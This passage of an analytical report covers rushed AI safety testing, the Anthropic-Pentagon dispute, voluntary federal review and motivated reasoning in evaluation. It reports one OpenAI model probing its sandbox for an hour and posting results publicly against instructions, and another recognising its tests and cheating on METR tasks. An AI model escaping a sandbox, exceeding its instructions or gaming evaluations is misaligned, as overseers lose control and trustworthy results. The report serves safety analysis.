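| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
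| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Both rulings can stand because the 2018 law's definition of risk is broader than the one Lin applied. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). But the courts disagree about the Pentagon's motive. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

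The September ruling matters for safety because it can apply to training as well as contracts. Under the majority's reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks may create a supply-chain risk even if its intentions are good. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law covered deception and subversion but not a supplier openly enforcing its own restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, wrote in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increased uncertainty for contractors.

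Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations with the Pentagon but kept the last two when threatened. The dispute was about permitted uses, and the court's account of the negotiations gives no sign that the Pentagon asked Anthropic to shorten its tests or release a model early.

Refusing was expensive, although the final cost is unclear. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's actions. The company estimated that the full measures could cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In March, Lin suspended the measures challenged in her court, which limited the immediate damage. Investors still paid more than expected for Anthropic's shares in November.

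Evidence about other developers is weaker. Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised the same concerns. In court, thirty-eight employees of major AI companies predicted that the punishment would discourage open debate about risks. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater", but OpenAI was a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost.

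### Voluntary review and the September pledge

While the Pentagon disputed Anthropic's limits, other parts of the government were becoming more cautious. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, announced agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, in addition to its existing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change from an earlier policy of rapid innovation without guardrails, meant to beat China. Rivalry with China had therefore had a more visible effect on government policy than on any company's tests.

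The White House then drafted an order that called on developers to submit certain models for review at least 90 days before release. Trump postponed signing it, saying he disliked parts of it. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), several technology figures had objected, including Elon Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, while OpenAI reportedly supported the draft. Burg and Worcester (2026) reported that the order Trump signed on 2 June asked companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before full release.

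The change cut the proposed review period by two-thirds, to 30 days, which is enough for quick tests but may be too short for long laboratory studies. This is a documented weakening of a safety measure, but rivalry with China may not have caused it. The reported objections came partly from people whose companies would have had to wait, so commercial pressure could explain the change equally well.

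The order also told agencies to speed up the use of AI in cyber defence and to prioritise prosecuting AI-enabled attacks (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*). The government therefore had an interest in using the models it reviewed. Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos by around April. A reviewer that wants a capability for itself may be very good at finding it, but may also have less reason to delay it.

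The companies that attended a White House meeting on 4 August agreed to the review arrangement. Forlini (2026) reported that the administration kept the details private, and Fortune (2026) reported that the public would not learn which models the arrangement covered or what thresholds it used, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company skipped a review or ignored officials' concerns.

Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Trump on 29 September, four days after the appeals court ruled against it. The companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power, and have an independent committee of the board review internal progress reports. They also agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as intended, and to try to stop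 models hacking other systems in unintended ways, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). He still opposed federal legislation, although he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety. He argued that self-policing could deal with the risks without slowing development (Israel National News, *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*, 2026). At the same event, he repeated his support for rapidly building more data centres, and Amodei said the companies had to work together to "win safely".

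## What is lost when safety tests are shortened

The 30-day review in Trump's June order is longer than any access that developers disclosed giving outside testers before a release in 2025 or early 2026. But testers had up to six months with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

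In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups just days to test new models. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week to test o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper's sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

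The contrast between six months and a few days probably exaggerates the change, because it compares the longest period for one model with the shortest for another. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models work on their own, had two to three weeks to test o3. The table shows some of the testing periods listed in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled the list from developers' and testers' reports, and miclchen spot-checked it, so individual entries may contain errors.

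| Model | Release | Outside tester | Testing time or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
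| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

These periods don't shrink steadily. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said that OpenAI gave testers much more access than usual for GPT-5, which allowed a more meaningful evaluation, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. But nearly all the periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice lists as appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks.

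Some testers had even less time by July 2026. They told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks, and that they often had limited use of the model through a connection shared with other testers (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models at all.

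### The week of tests for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of rushed safety testing is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Staff squeezed the tests for catastrophic risk into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, according to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted. The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. One person told the Post that "we basically failed at the process."

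A member of the team that ran the tests said a week was enough to complete them, but admitted the timing was "squeezed" and that the team did not want to repeat it. OpenAI denied cutting corners. The week covered only part of the testing. According to OpenAI's system card, more than 100 outside testers began working with versions of GPT-4o in early March, but they continued until late June, about six weeks after the launch.

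### Can automation replace time?

OpenAI replied to the 2025 report that automated tests had made the process faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness, according to Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*.

Automation clearly saves time when testers already know what to look for. A program can ask a model thousands of questions overnight and mark the answers. In Astra's case, an automated hacking test gave OpenAI an early warning, which its experts then confirmed. The harder claim is that faster testing loses nothing, and there are at least three ways to check it:

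- OpenAI could run its current automated tests on the original GPT-4 and see whether they find, within days, the dangerous abilities that people took much longer to find.
- Researchers could secretly train a fault into a model and compare how often a fast test and a slow one detect it.
- Developers could publish every serious fault that they discover after release. If automation loses nothing, these discoveries should not become more common as testing periods shrink.

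Heidecke's remark about balance is a judgement and does not supply evidence of this kind.

### What testers do with more time

Testers first have to draw out a model's full ability, because a poor score may only mean that they used the model badly. METR, for example, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its first estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes. Staff then read many of the failed runs and found seven tasks that were faulty or unclear. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes.

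METR also gave the model a larger budget of text to work with than any model before it, and tried two other scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work), though its comparison of the scaffolds was imperfect. None of these checks changed its conclusion that the model posed a low risk, but METR needed time to find that out. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports that METR had tried only simple scaffolds on o3 and expected higher scores with more effort. Developers need to know the most a model can do, and a test like that gives only a lower bound.

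A determined attacker may also train a model further, for example on virology data. OpenAI had promised to test for this by training special versions of its models, which requires custom data and outside experts. It did so only with older, less capable models, according to the Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*.

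A test shorter than a week cannot show how a model behaves over a week of work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. OpenAI told it to post some results only on the company's Slack, but the public instructions for the task said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when they met such barriers. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured this behaviour, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures it had seen.

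Trials with human experts are slow too. Developers have to recruit the experts, who then have to learn how a model behaves before they can misuse it well. For GPT-4o, OpenAI booked evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. Windows Central reported that, according to one person involved in testing GPT-4, testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the work. If OpenAI had used the same methods but stopped after three weeks, it would have released GPT-4 without knowing about them. This is one anonymous account, and testers now have better methods, but it is direct evidence that extra weeks once made a difference.

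### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

Some failures are so rare that testers need thousands of runs to see one. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that *n* independent test runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, statisticians look for the *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

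(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and it gives a 95 per cent upper bound. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate | Chance that the test would reveal a fault that occurs once in 1,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
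| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 500 | over 99% |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But after 300 runs without a failure, the developer can't rule out 10,000 failures in a million uses, and after 6,000 such runs it can't rule out 500.

If each run takes an hour and testers can do ten at once, 300 runs take 30 hours and 6,000 take 25 days. If each run takes a day, testers can finish only 70 in a one-week test, and the upper bound is about 4 per cent. They could finish sooner by doing more runs at once, so a cap on their access matters as much as the number of days.

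Even a long test can't establish very low failure rates through repeated runs alone. Testers would need about three million runs without a disaster to show that a model causes one less than once in a million uses. Developers therefore need other evidence about the rarest and worst failures, such as proof that their safeguards would stop the damage.

### When use differs from testing

The rule of three holds only if the test runs resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's real tasks last several days, the model fails in a tenth of those, and the test contains only short tasks. The testers see 6,000 clean runs and calculate that there will be at most 500 failures in a million uses. There will be 1,000, because 10,000 of the million tasks will be long and the model will fail in a tenth of them. A million more clean short runs would lower the calculated maximum, but they still wouldn't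 test the long tasks in which the model fails.

The runs must also be independent. If testers repeat 60 tasks 100 times each, and whether the model fails depends mostly on the task, they learn little more than they would from 60 runs. The bound is then closer to 5 per cent than to 0.05 per cent. And an attacker keeps trying requests until one works, rather than picking them at random.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model often reasoned about the test environment. METR (2026) warned that if later models misbehave less, they may only have learned to avoid detection. Developers can also leave a whole type of fault out of the tests that decide a launch. In 2025, the checks that could block a release at OpenAI dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and none stopped a GPT-4o update that flattered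 people excessively.

OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything, and that a developer should first release a model to a few users, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. This is a good way to find faults that the company can undo, but a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because even one success would be too many. A limited release also takes time, so a company in a hurry has the same reason to shorten it as to shorten tests.

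### Testing the right version in time

OpenAI has often given testers a checkpoint, a version of a model still in training. A former member of its technical staff called it "bad practice" to test one version and release another. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, a claim that a short comparison could test.

Early testing leaves a developer time to act on what testers find. METR finished its work on o1-preview three days before OpenAI released the model. For GPT-5, it started with a checkpoint and delivered its first results six days before release. In that time, a developer might add a filter but could hardly retrain the model. If the results are alarming, it must delay a planned launch or go ahead anyway. OpenAI prepared for this with GPT-4o by agreeing to launch an earlier, already tested version if the new one looked dangerous. A plan like that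 makes an unwelcome result much easier to accept.

The Hugging Face intrusion happened too early for a test of the final checkpoint to catch it, as Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). The best approach is probably to test throughout training and repeat the most important tests on the final version.

### Late and missing safety reports

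Outsiders can judge whether a test was long enough only if the developer publishes what it did. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. The company published a short model card about three weeks later and added fuller safety results at the end of April. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a public AI safety commitment it made in 2024. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

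Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report and published one on 20 August. OpenAI had also been late with GPT-4o, publishing its system card almost three months after the launch.

A company may test thoroughly and write up the results slowly, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were short. But people used these models for weeks while outside researchers had no way to check whether they were. *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* describes the company's later promise to share some test results on a regularly updated web page. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model. The law makes long gaps like those of 2025 harder to justify, but a report published on time can still describe rushed tests.

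### Competition, computing costs and outgrown benchmarks

Competition is only one reason for weak tests. One way to separate the causes is to ask whether another month would have helped.

OpenAI would probably have tested GPT-4o for longer without pressure to release it. Leaders had fixed the launch date, staff complained about the schedule, and the company said it would allow more time in future. The evidence on o3 is weaker because it depends on anonymous sources for both the short testing periods and the motive for them.

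When testers lack computing, an extra month helps only if they also get more access to the model. Larger tests use more computing, and some need other expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost at least $1 million. These costs would exist even if the developer had no rivals, but a developer that can afford to train a frontier model also chooses how much computing to give its testers.

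Benchmarks are standard sets of test tasks, and models can become too capable for them to measure. For example, when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how METR counted the cheating. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on other scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. Another month with the same tasks would not have produced a robust figure, since METR needed tasks that were harder both to complete and to cheat on.

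The causes can reinforce one another. When companies release models more often, testers have less time to build new benchmarks between releases. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that testing periods are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because developers grant access voluntarily.

A fixed minimum testing period for every company would deal with competition most directly, because none could get ahead by finishing its tests in three days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a law restricting each new checkpoint to safety testing for a set number of days, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. But waiting does not guarantee good testing. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research is due to last four months, yet Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed it so much that it might not reach a definite finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo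 Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

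## Motivated reasoning: what it is and what experiments show

Longer tests make a release safer only if people accept results they don't like. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence to favour the conclusion one wants, usually without realising it. A developer's staff could run every planned test, report every score accurately and still release a dangerous model because they found reasons to discount the bad scores.

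The best-known account is Kunda's (1990) review of psychological research, *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*. It defines a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning. It distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever that is, from directional goals, where the person wants one particular answer.

The goal of being accurate and a directional goal, which is the wish to reach a particular conclusion, both influence which memories, rules and methods people use. People who want to be accurate tend to consider more evidence and think about it harder. In the experiments Kunda reviewed, they relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, while time pressure made such biases worse. People with a directional goal search their memory for support and don't realize they would have found different support if they had wanted a different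 conclusion. For example, students who want to believe they will do well may recall more of their past successes than failures.

In Kunda's account, people try to be rational, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. Because the case is a real argument, they don't realise that it uses only part of what they know. Strong contrary evidence often forces them to give up the conclusion. Motivated reasoning therefore has the most influence when the evidence is ambiguous, as it often is when a developer makes a "holistic judgment" about a model.

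### Lying, optimism, groupthink and ignorance

Suppose a week before a launch, a test suggests that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The safety team hopes the result is wrong. It inspects the test, finds that the grader gave credit for vague answers, and dismisses the result. It doesn't look for similar flaws in the tests that showed no danger. This is motivated reasoning, even if the flaw in the grader is real.

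Several other failures could lead to the same release:

- A manager believes the alarm but tells the board that it was false. That is lying.
- An engineer expects the safeguards to hold because they held on the last three models, and would say the same about a rival's model. That is honest optimism, which may be mistaken but doesn't depend on who gains.
- Most of a review committee privately thinks the alarm is real, but each member keeps quiet because the others seem content. That is groupthink, in which the wish to agree suppresses doubt. The same committee could just as easily agree on a needless delay.
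- Nobody has thought of testing for the ability, so there is no alarm to dismiss. That is plain ignorance.

An outsider who sees only the decision can't tell whether it came from lying, ignorance or motivated reasoning. It helps to ask whether the team would have accepted the same test, flaws included, if it had shown that the model was safe. The remedy also depends on the cause. Penalties may deter lying and better tests may correct ignorance, but they may not help when someone sincerely believes the alarm was false, because that person isn't knowingly hiding anything and already has the test result.

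### A second look at bad news

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied how people react to unwelcome medical results. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes the design. Ditto and Lopez told participants that they would be tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each participant put saliva on a strip and waited to see if it turned green. Some believed that green meant they had the deficiency, and others believed it meant they didn't.

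The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour, so everyone saw the same result. The group for whom it was bad news waited longer before accepting it than the group for whom it was good news.

Checking a result is sensible, since tests do make mistakes. But checking only the bad results changes what a good result means. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 models, of which 300 are dangerous. The test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models and falsely flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore flags 240 dangerous models and 70 safe ones, and it passes 60 dangerous models and 630 safe ones. The chance that a model is dangerous after a pass is

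60 / (60 + 630) = 8.7%.

Now suppose the staff look into every alarm and find a reason to explain away half of them, and that they do this as often for dangerous models as for safe ones. Another 120 dangerous models and 35 safe ones now pass, so the chance becomes

180 / (180 + 665) = 21.3%.

Nobody has lied, and the staff may have had a plausible reason for every dismissal. But three times as many dangerous models get through, and an outsider who knows only the test's error rates will still calculate an 8.7 per cent chance that a model that passes is dangerous. If the staff explained away every alarm, the true chance would be 30 per cent, the same as with no test.

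The staff might do better by running a second test that is as accurate as the first and whose errors are independent of the first test's. The table shows what happens if they run it on only some of the models.

| Procedure | Models that pass | Dangerous models among them | Chance of danger after a pass | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 690 | 60 | 8.7% | 70 |
| Explain away half of all alarms | 845 | 180 | 21.3% | 35 |
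| Retest flagged models and clear those that pass | 801 | 108 | 13.5% | 7 |
| Retest passing models and stop those that fail | 579 | 12 | 2.1% | 133 |

Even if the second test is honest, giving it only to flagged models raises the danger to 13.5 per cent. A developer could defend that policy because it clears 63 safe models that the first test wrongly flagged, but the developer would have to report the higher figure. Retesting only the models that passed lowers the danger but holds back almost a fifth of the safe models.

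### Could the extra doubt be rational?

The main rival explanation is that people doubt bad news because it conflicts with what they already have good reason to believe. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s argued this could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning. In their view, people might reach flattering conclusions because those conclusions seemed more plausible, regardless of what they wanted to believe.

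With the test in the example, a reviewer who thought beforehand that a model had a 30 per cent chance of being dangerous should raise that to 77 per cent after an alarm. A reviewer who started at 5 per cent should raise it only to about 30 per cent, and would be right to think that the alarm is probably false, whatever result they wanted. Likewise, someone who feels perfectly well has some reason to doubt a paper strip that indicates a dangerous deficiency, so Ditto and Lopez's result doesn't establish that wishes caused the doubt.

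This defence holds only if the second reviewer has a reason for the 5 per cent that doesn't come from wanting a release, and still treats the model as six times as likely to be dangerous as before. The reviewer also can't dismiss the alarm because the model is probably safe and then cite the lack of valid alarms as evidence that it is safe, because that counts the same belief twice.

Researchers can separate the effect of wishes from the effect of earlier beliefs by randomly assigning people to two groups that gain from different answers. The groups then start with the same beliefs on average. If they read the same documents and still disagree systematically, earlier beliefs can't explain it, and at least one group must be wrong.

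### Roles assigned at random

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer used this method in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). Autor's lecture slides, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), describe the details. Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a car driver. They guessed how much the judge had awarded, earning a $1 bonus if they were within $5,000, and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Then one played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they had 30 minutes to settle. Every $10,000 in the case was worth $1 in real money, and delay cost both sides legal fees. If they failed to settle, the judge's actual award of $30,560 applied.

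Half the pairs learned their roles before reading the testimony. The others read it and made their guesses first, then learned their roles just before negotiating. Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. Once the researchers controlled for the gap between the two sides' estimates, the timing no longer seemed to matter, which suggests that learning roles early made settlement less likely by changing how people read the testimony. A likely reason, given in Autor's slides, is that it is easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

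Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on computers and again found fewer settlements when people knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller than in the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They still judged the replication successful, partly because people's tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

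There is stronger evidence that a role biases judgement than that reading the material first prevents this bias. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers’ Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, analysed a classroom exercise that 391 law students completed over six semesters. In groups of three, they argued a real insider-trading case before an imaginary Supreme Court, with one student representing the government, one representing the defendant, and one playing a judge. Afterwards they predicted anonymously who would win.

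About 50 per cent of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40 per cent of the judges and 20 per cent of those who had argued against it. In most semesters the students had received their roles less than an hour earlier, yet the gap was about as large as in the semester when they had five days to prepare. Spamann notes that a gap of 30 points could arise even if 70 per cent of the students were unaffected.

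Assigning roles at random rules out different starting beliefs as the cause of the bias, but it doesn't prove that the students' wish to win caused it. They gained nothing if their side won, and had already finished arguing when they made their predictions. Spamann therefore prefers the term "role-induced bias" and thinks that arguing for one side may distort how people see the evidence even without a motive. The danger for a safety team is similar either way, because people whose job is to get a model released may come to see its test results more favourably whether or not they will receive a bonus.

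### Auditors, agents and private beliefs

In auditing, as in safety evaluation, a company pays someone to judge it, and outsiders rely on the judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from a large American firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The rest read that they worked for an outside investor considering buying into the company.

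The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. This difference was statistically significant, but a similar difference in how the two groups valued the disputed items was not. The auditors had reason to be careful, because their previous employer, Arthur Andersen, had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title. Their only connection to the company was a sentence on a page, so a real client might influence them more.

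To find out whether people believe their own biased reports, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 paid volunteers, who were not auditors. In each group of four, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a company, and each had an agent as an adviser. After giving their public advice, the agents told the experimenter privately what they thought the company was worth. A panel of eight professors had valued it at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of that figure.

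The agents still favoured their own side, even though by then they had every reason to be honest. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Buyers' agents told the researchers that their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

These private estimates didn't differ significantly between agents who received a flat fee, agents who shared in their side's result, and agents who hoped their side would reward them with more work. With only 56 agents in all, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A third experiment, with everyone on a flat fee, found the same kind of gap, and letting agents get to know their buyer or seller didn't significantly widen it.

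Moore and colleagues use these results to explain how honest auditors can produce bad audits. A person who doesn't notice a bias can't decide to stop it, yet laws against fraud assume that auditors would choose to be objective if harsher penalties gave them a reason. Auditors know their clients personally, while the investors who might lose money are strangers. They can also expect trouble soon after an unfavourable report, whereas punishment for a bad audit is unlikely and years away. Auditors who did their own valuation first were just as affected by who had hired them, although Moore and colleagues had suspected that approving a client's figures invites more bias than working out one's own.

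Studies of professionals at work suggest the same, although they are harder to interpret. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found a similar bias among teachers' unions and school boards. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) cites research on about 2,000 California civil trials. Plaintiffs did worse at trial than under an offer they had turned down in 61 per cent of cases, and defendants did in 24 per cent. A lawyer's years of experience made no difference. But cases reach trial only when settlement fails, so the sample probably overrepresented overconfident people.

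### Which remedies should work

Good intentions and warnings do little to reduce the bias. Before some of Spamann's students made their predictions, a message reminded them that they were now neutral observers and no longer advocates. The gap between the two sides was 26 points with the message and 31 without it. That difference could easily be chance, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes earlier work in which explaining the bias to people had no effect on it. Participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune.

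Paying people for accuracy doesn't seem to help much either. Stark and Milyavsky report that participants in Engel and Glockner's *Role Induced Bias in Court* (2014) could earn 100 euros by correctly predicting a court's ruling, and that the reward did not reduce the bias. Several teams using different methods have found that trying to be objective is not enough, which makes this the best-supported conclusion about remedies.

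None of these experiments tested what happens when people disclose a conflict of interest to those relying on their judgement. But Moore and colleagues' second experiment suggests that disclosure would help little. The agents admitted that their roles had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much, so anyone who corrected only for the admitted bias would have corrected far too little. It would be more useful for a developer to disclose how many alarms it had explained away, because an outsider could use that number to recalculate the 8.7 per cent.

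Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case has worked better. Babcock and colleagues tried this with 98 business students, using the motorcycle lawsuit. The average gap between the two sides' predictions of the award fell from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35 to 4 per cent. Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students and found that the exercise reduced bias in predictions but not in views of what was fair. They also report that other researchers found no benefit from a similar exercise with practising lawyers in real cases, perhaps because those lawyers cared more about the outcome. A safety team could write the best case against a release with little effort, but these mixed results suggest it shouldn't rely on that alone.

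A developer can also write down, before anyone sees the results, which score counts as an alarm, how to count refusals and what would justify throwing out a test. Staff then can't choose whichever rule gives the answer they want. In Astra's biology test, for instance, the rule for counting refusals determined whether the model exceeded the cut-off.

The support for this remedy is indirect. Kunda reports that telling people they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if they were told before seeing the evidence. The 1995 lawsuit experiment also suggests that early, neutral judgements last, but the replication weakened that result. Fixed rules also have a drawback, because some alarms do come from broken tests. A good rule would let staff discard a broken test but require them to look for the same fault in tests that the model passed. Who writes the rules also matters, because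 people who want a release can set a lenient standard in advance.

Removing the stake goes further, and Moore and colleagues thought that ending partisan allegiances might be the only way to end conflicts of interest. Their results suggest that money is only part of the stake, because agents on a flat fee were still biased. A developer that stopped paying its safety staff bonuses for launches might therefore change little if those staff still worked for the people who wanted the launch. Having them answer to someone who gains nothing from a release is more promising. The auditors' experiment supports this most directly because it changed only whom they worked for. But the difference was eight percentage points in invented cases, so it is weak evidence of how large the benefit would be at an AI company.

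## How wishful readings enter AI safety reports

The experiments on motivated reasoning used students, auditors and paid volunteers. At an AI company, the same bias could enter at several points in reaching a conclusion such as "the risk is acceptable". Someone has to choose the test, decide how to score it and which score would mean danger, deal with results that don't fit, and find a substitute when models become too capable for the test.

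### Choosing the test and the pass mark

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) examined reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He concluded that the companies usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, show that a model is safe.

The number of attempts counted in scoring can greatly change a result. In one test of its model's ability to do AI research, Google DeepMind gave the model a single attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. For example, a model that solves any given task 15 per cent of the time has about a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.85⁸) of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. The lower figure is the relevant one for a user who needs the first answer to be right, but many researchers and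 attackers can check answers and discard the failures, so the higher figure suits them better. Anthropic had once planned to give its models ten attempts at such tasks, but then gave them one.

The way testers set up a model also affects its score. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24, although METR had already got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic said the scores were not directly comparable. Stein-Perlman accepted that there might be a good reason but wanted the company to give it.

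His main complaint about pass marks was that readers often couldn't find them. OpenAI said its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities partly because they did not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, but it didn't say what score would have been sufficient. One of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70 per cent of those challenges. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed its models only "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. OpenAI did treat that as a warning, and in June 2025 it set out stronger safeguards and wider testing for biology, as it recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

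Even a published cutoff can still leave room for interpretation. Anthropic had a set of research tasks on which a score below 0.6 would rule out that a model had reached its next threshold for AI research. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 and its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 0.6124. Anthropic had chosen a cautious cutoff and said only that higher scores would need closer scrutiny, so neither result proved that a model was dangerous. But the test could no longer rule out the threshold, so Anthropic had to look to other evidence for reassurance.

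### The staff survey for Claude Opus 4.6

The threshold was the ability to do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of the automated tests of this ability to be useful. Anthropic explained in the model's system card that it therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether better tools and scaffolding could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

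Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the other five directly and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The system card gave the final result as 0 of 16.

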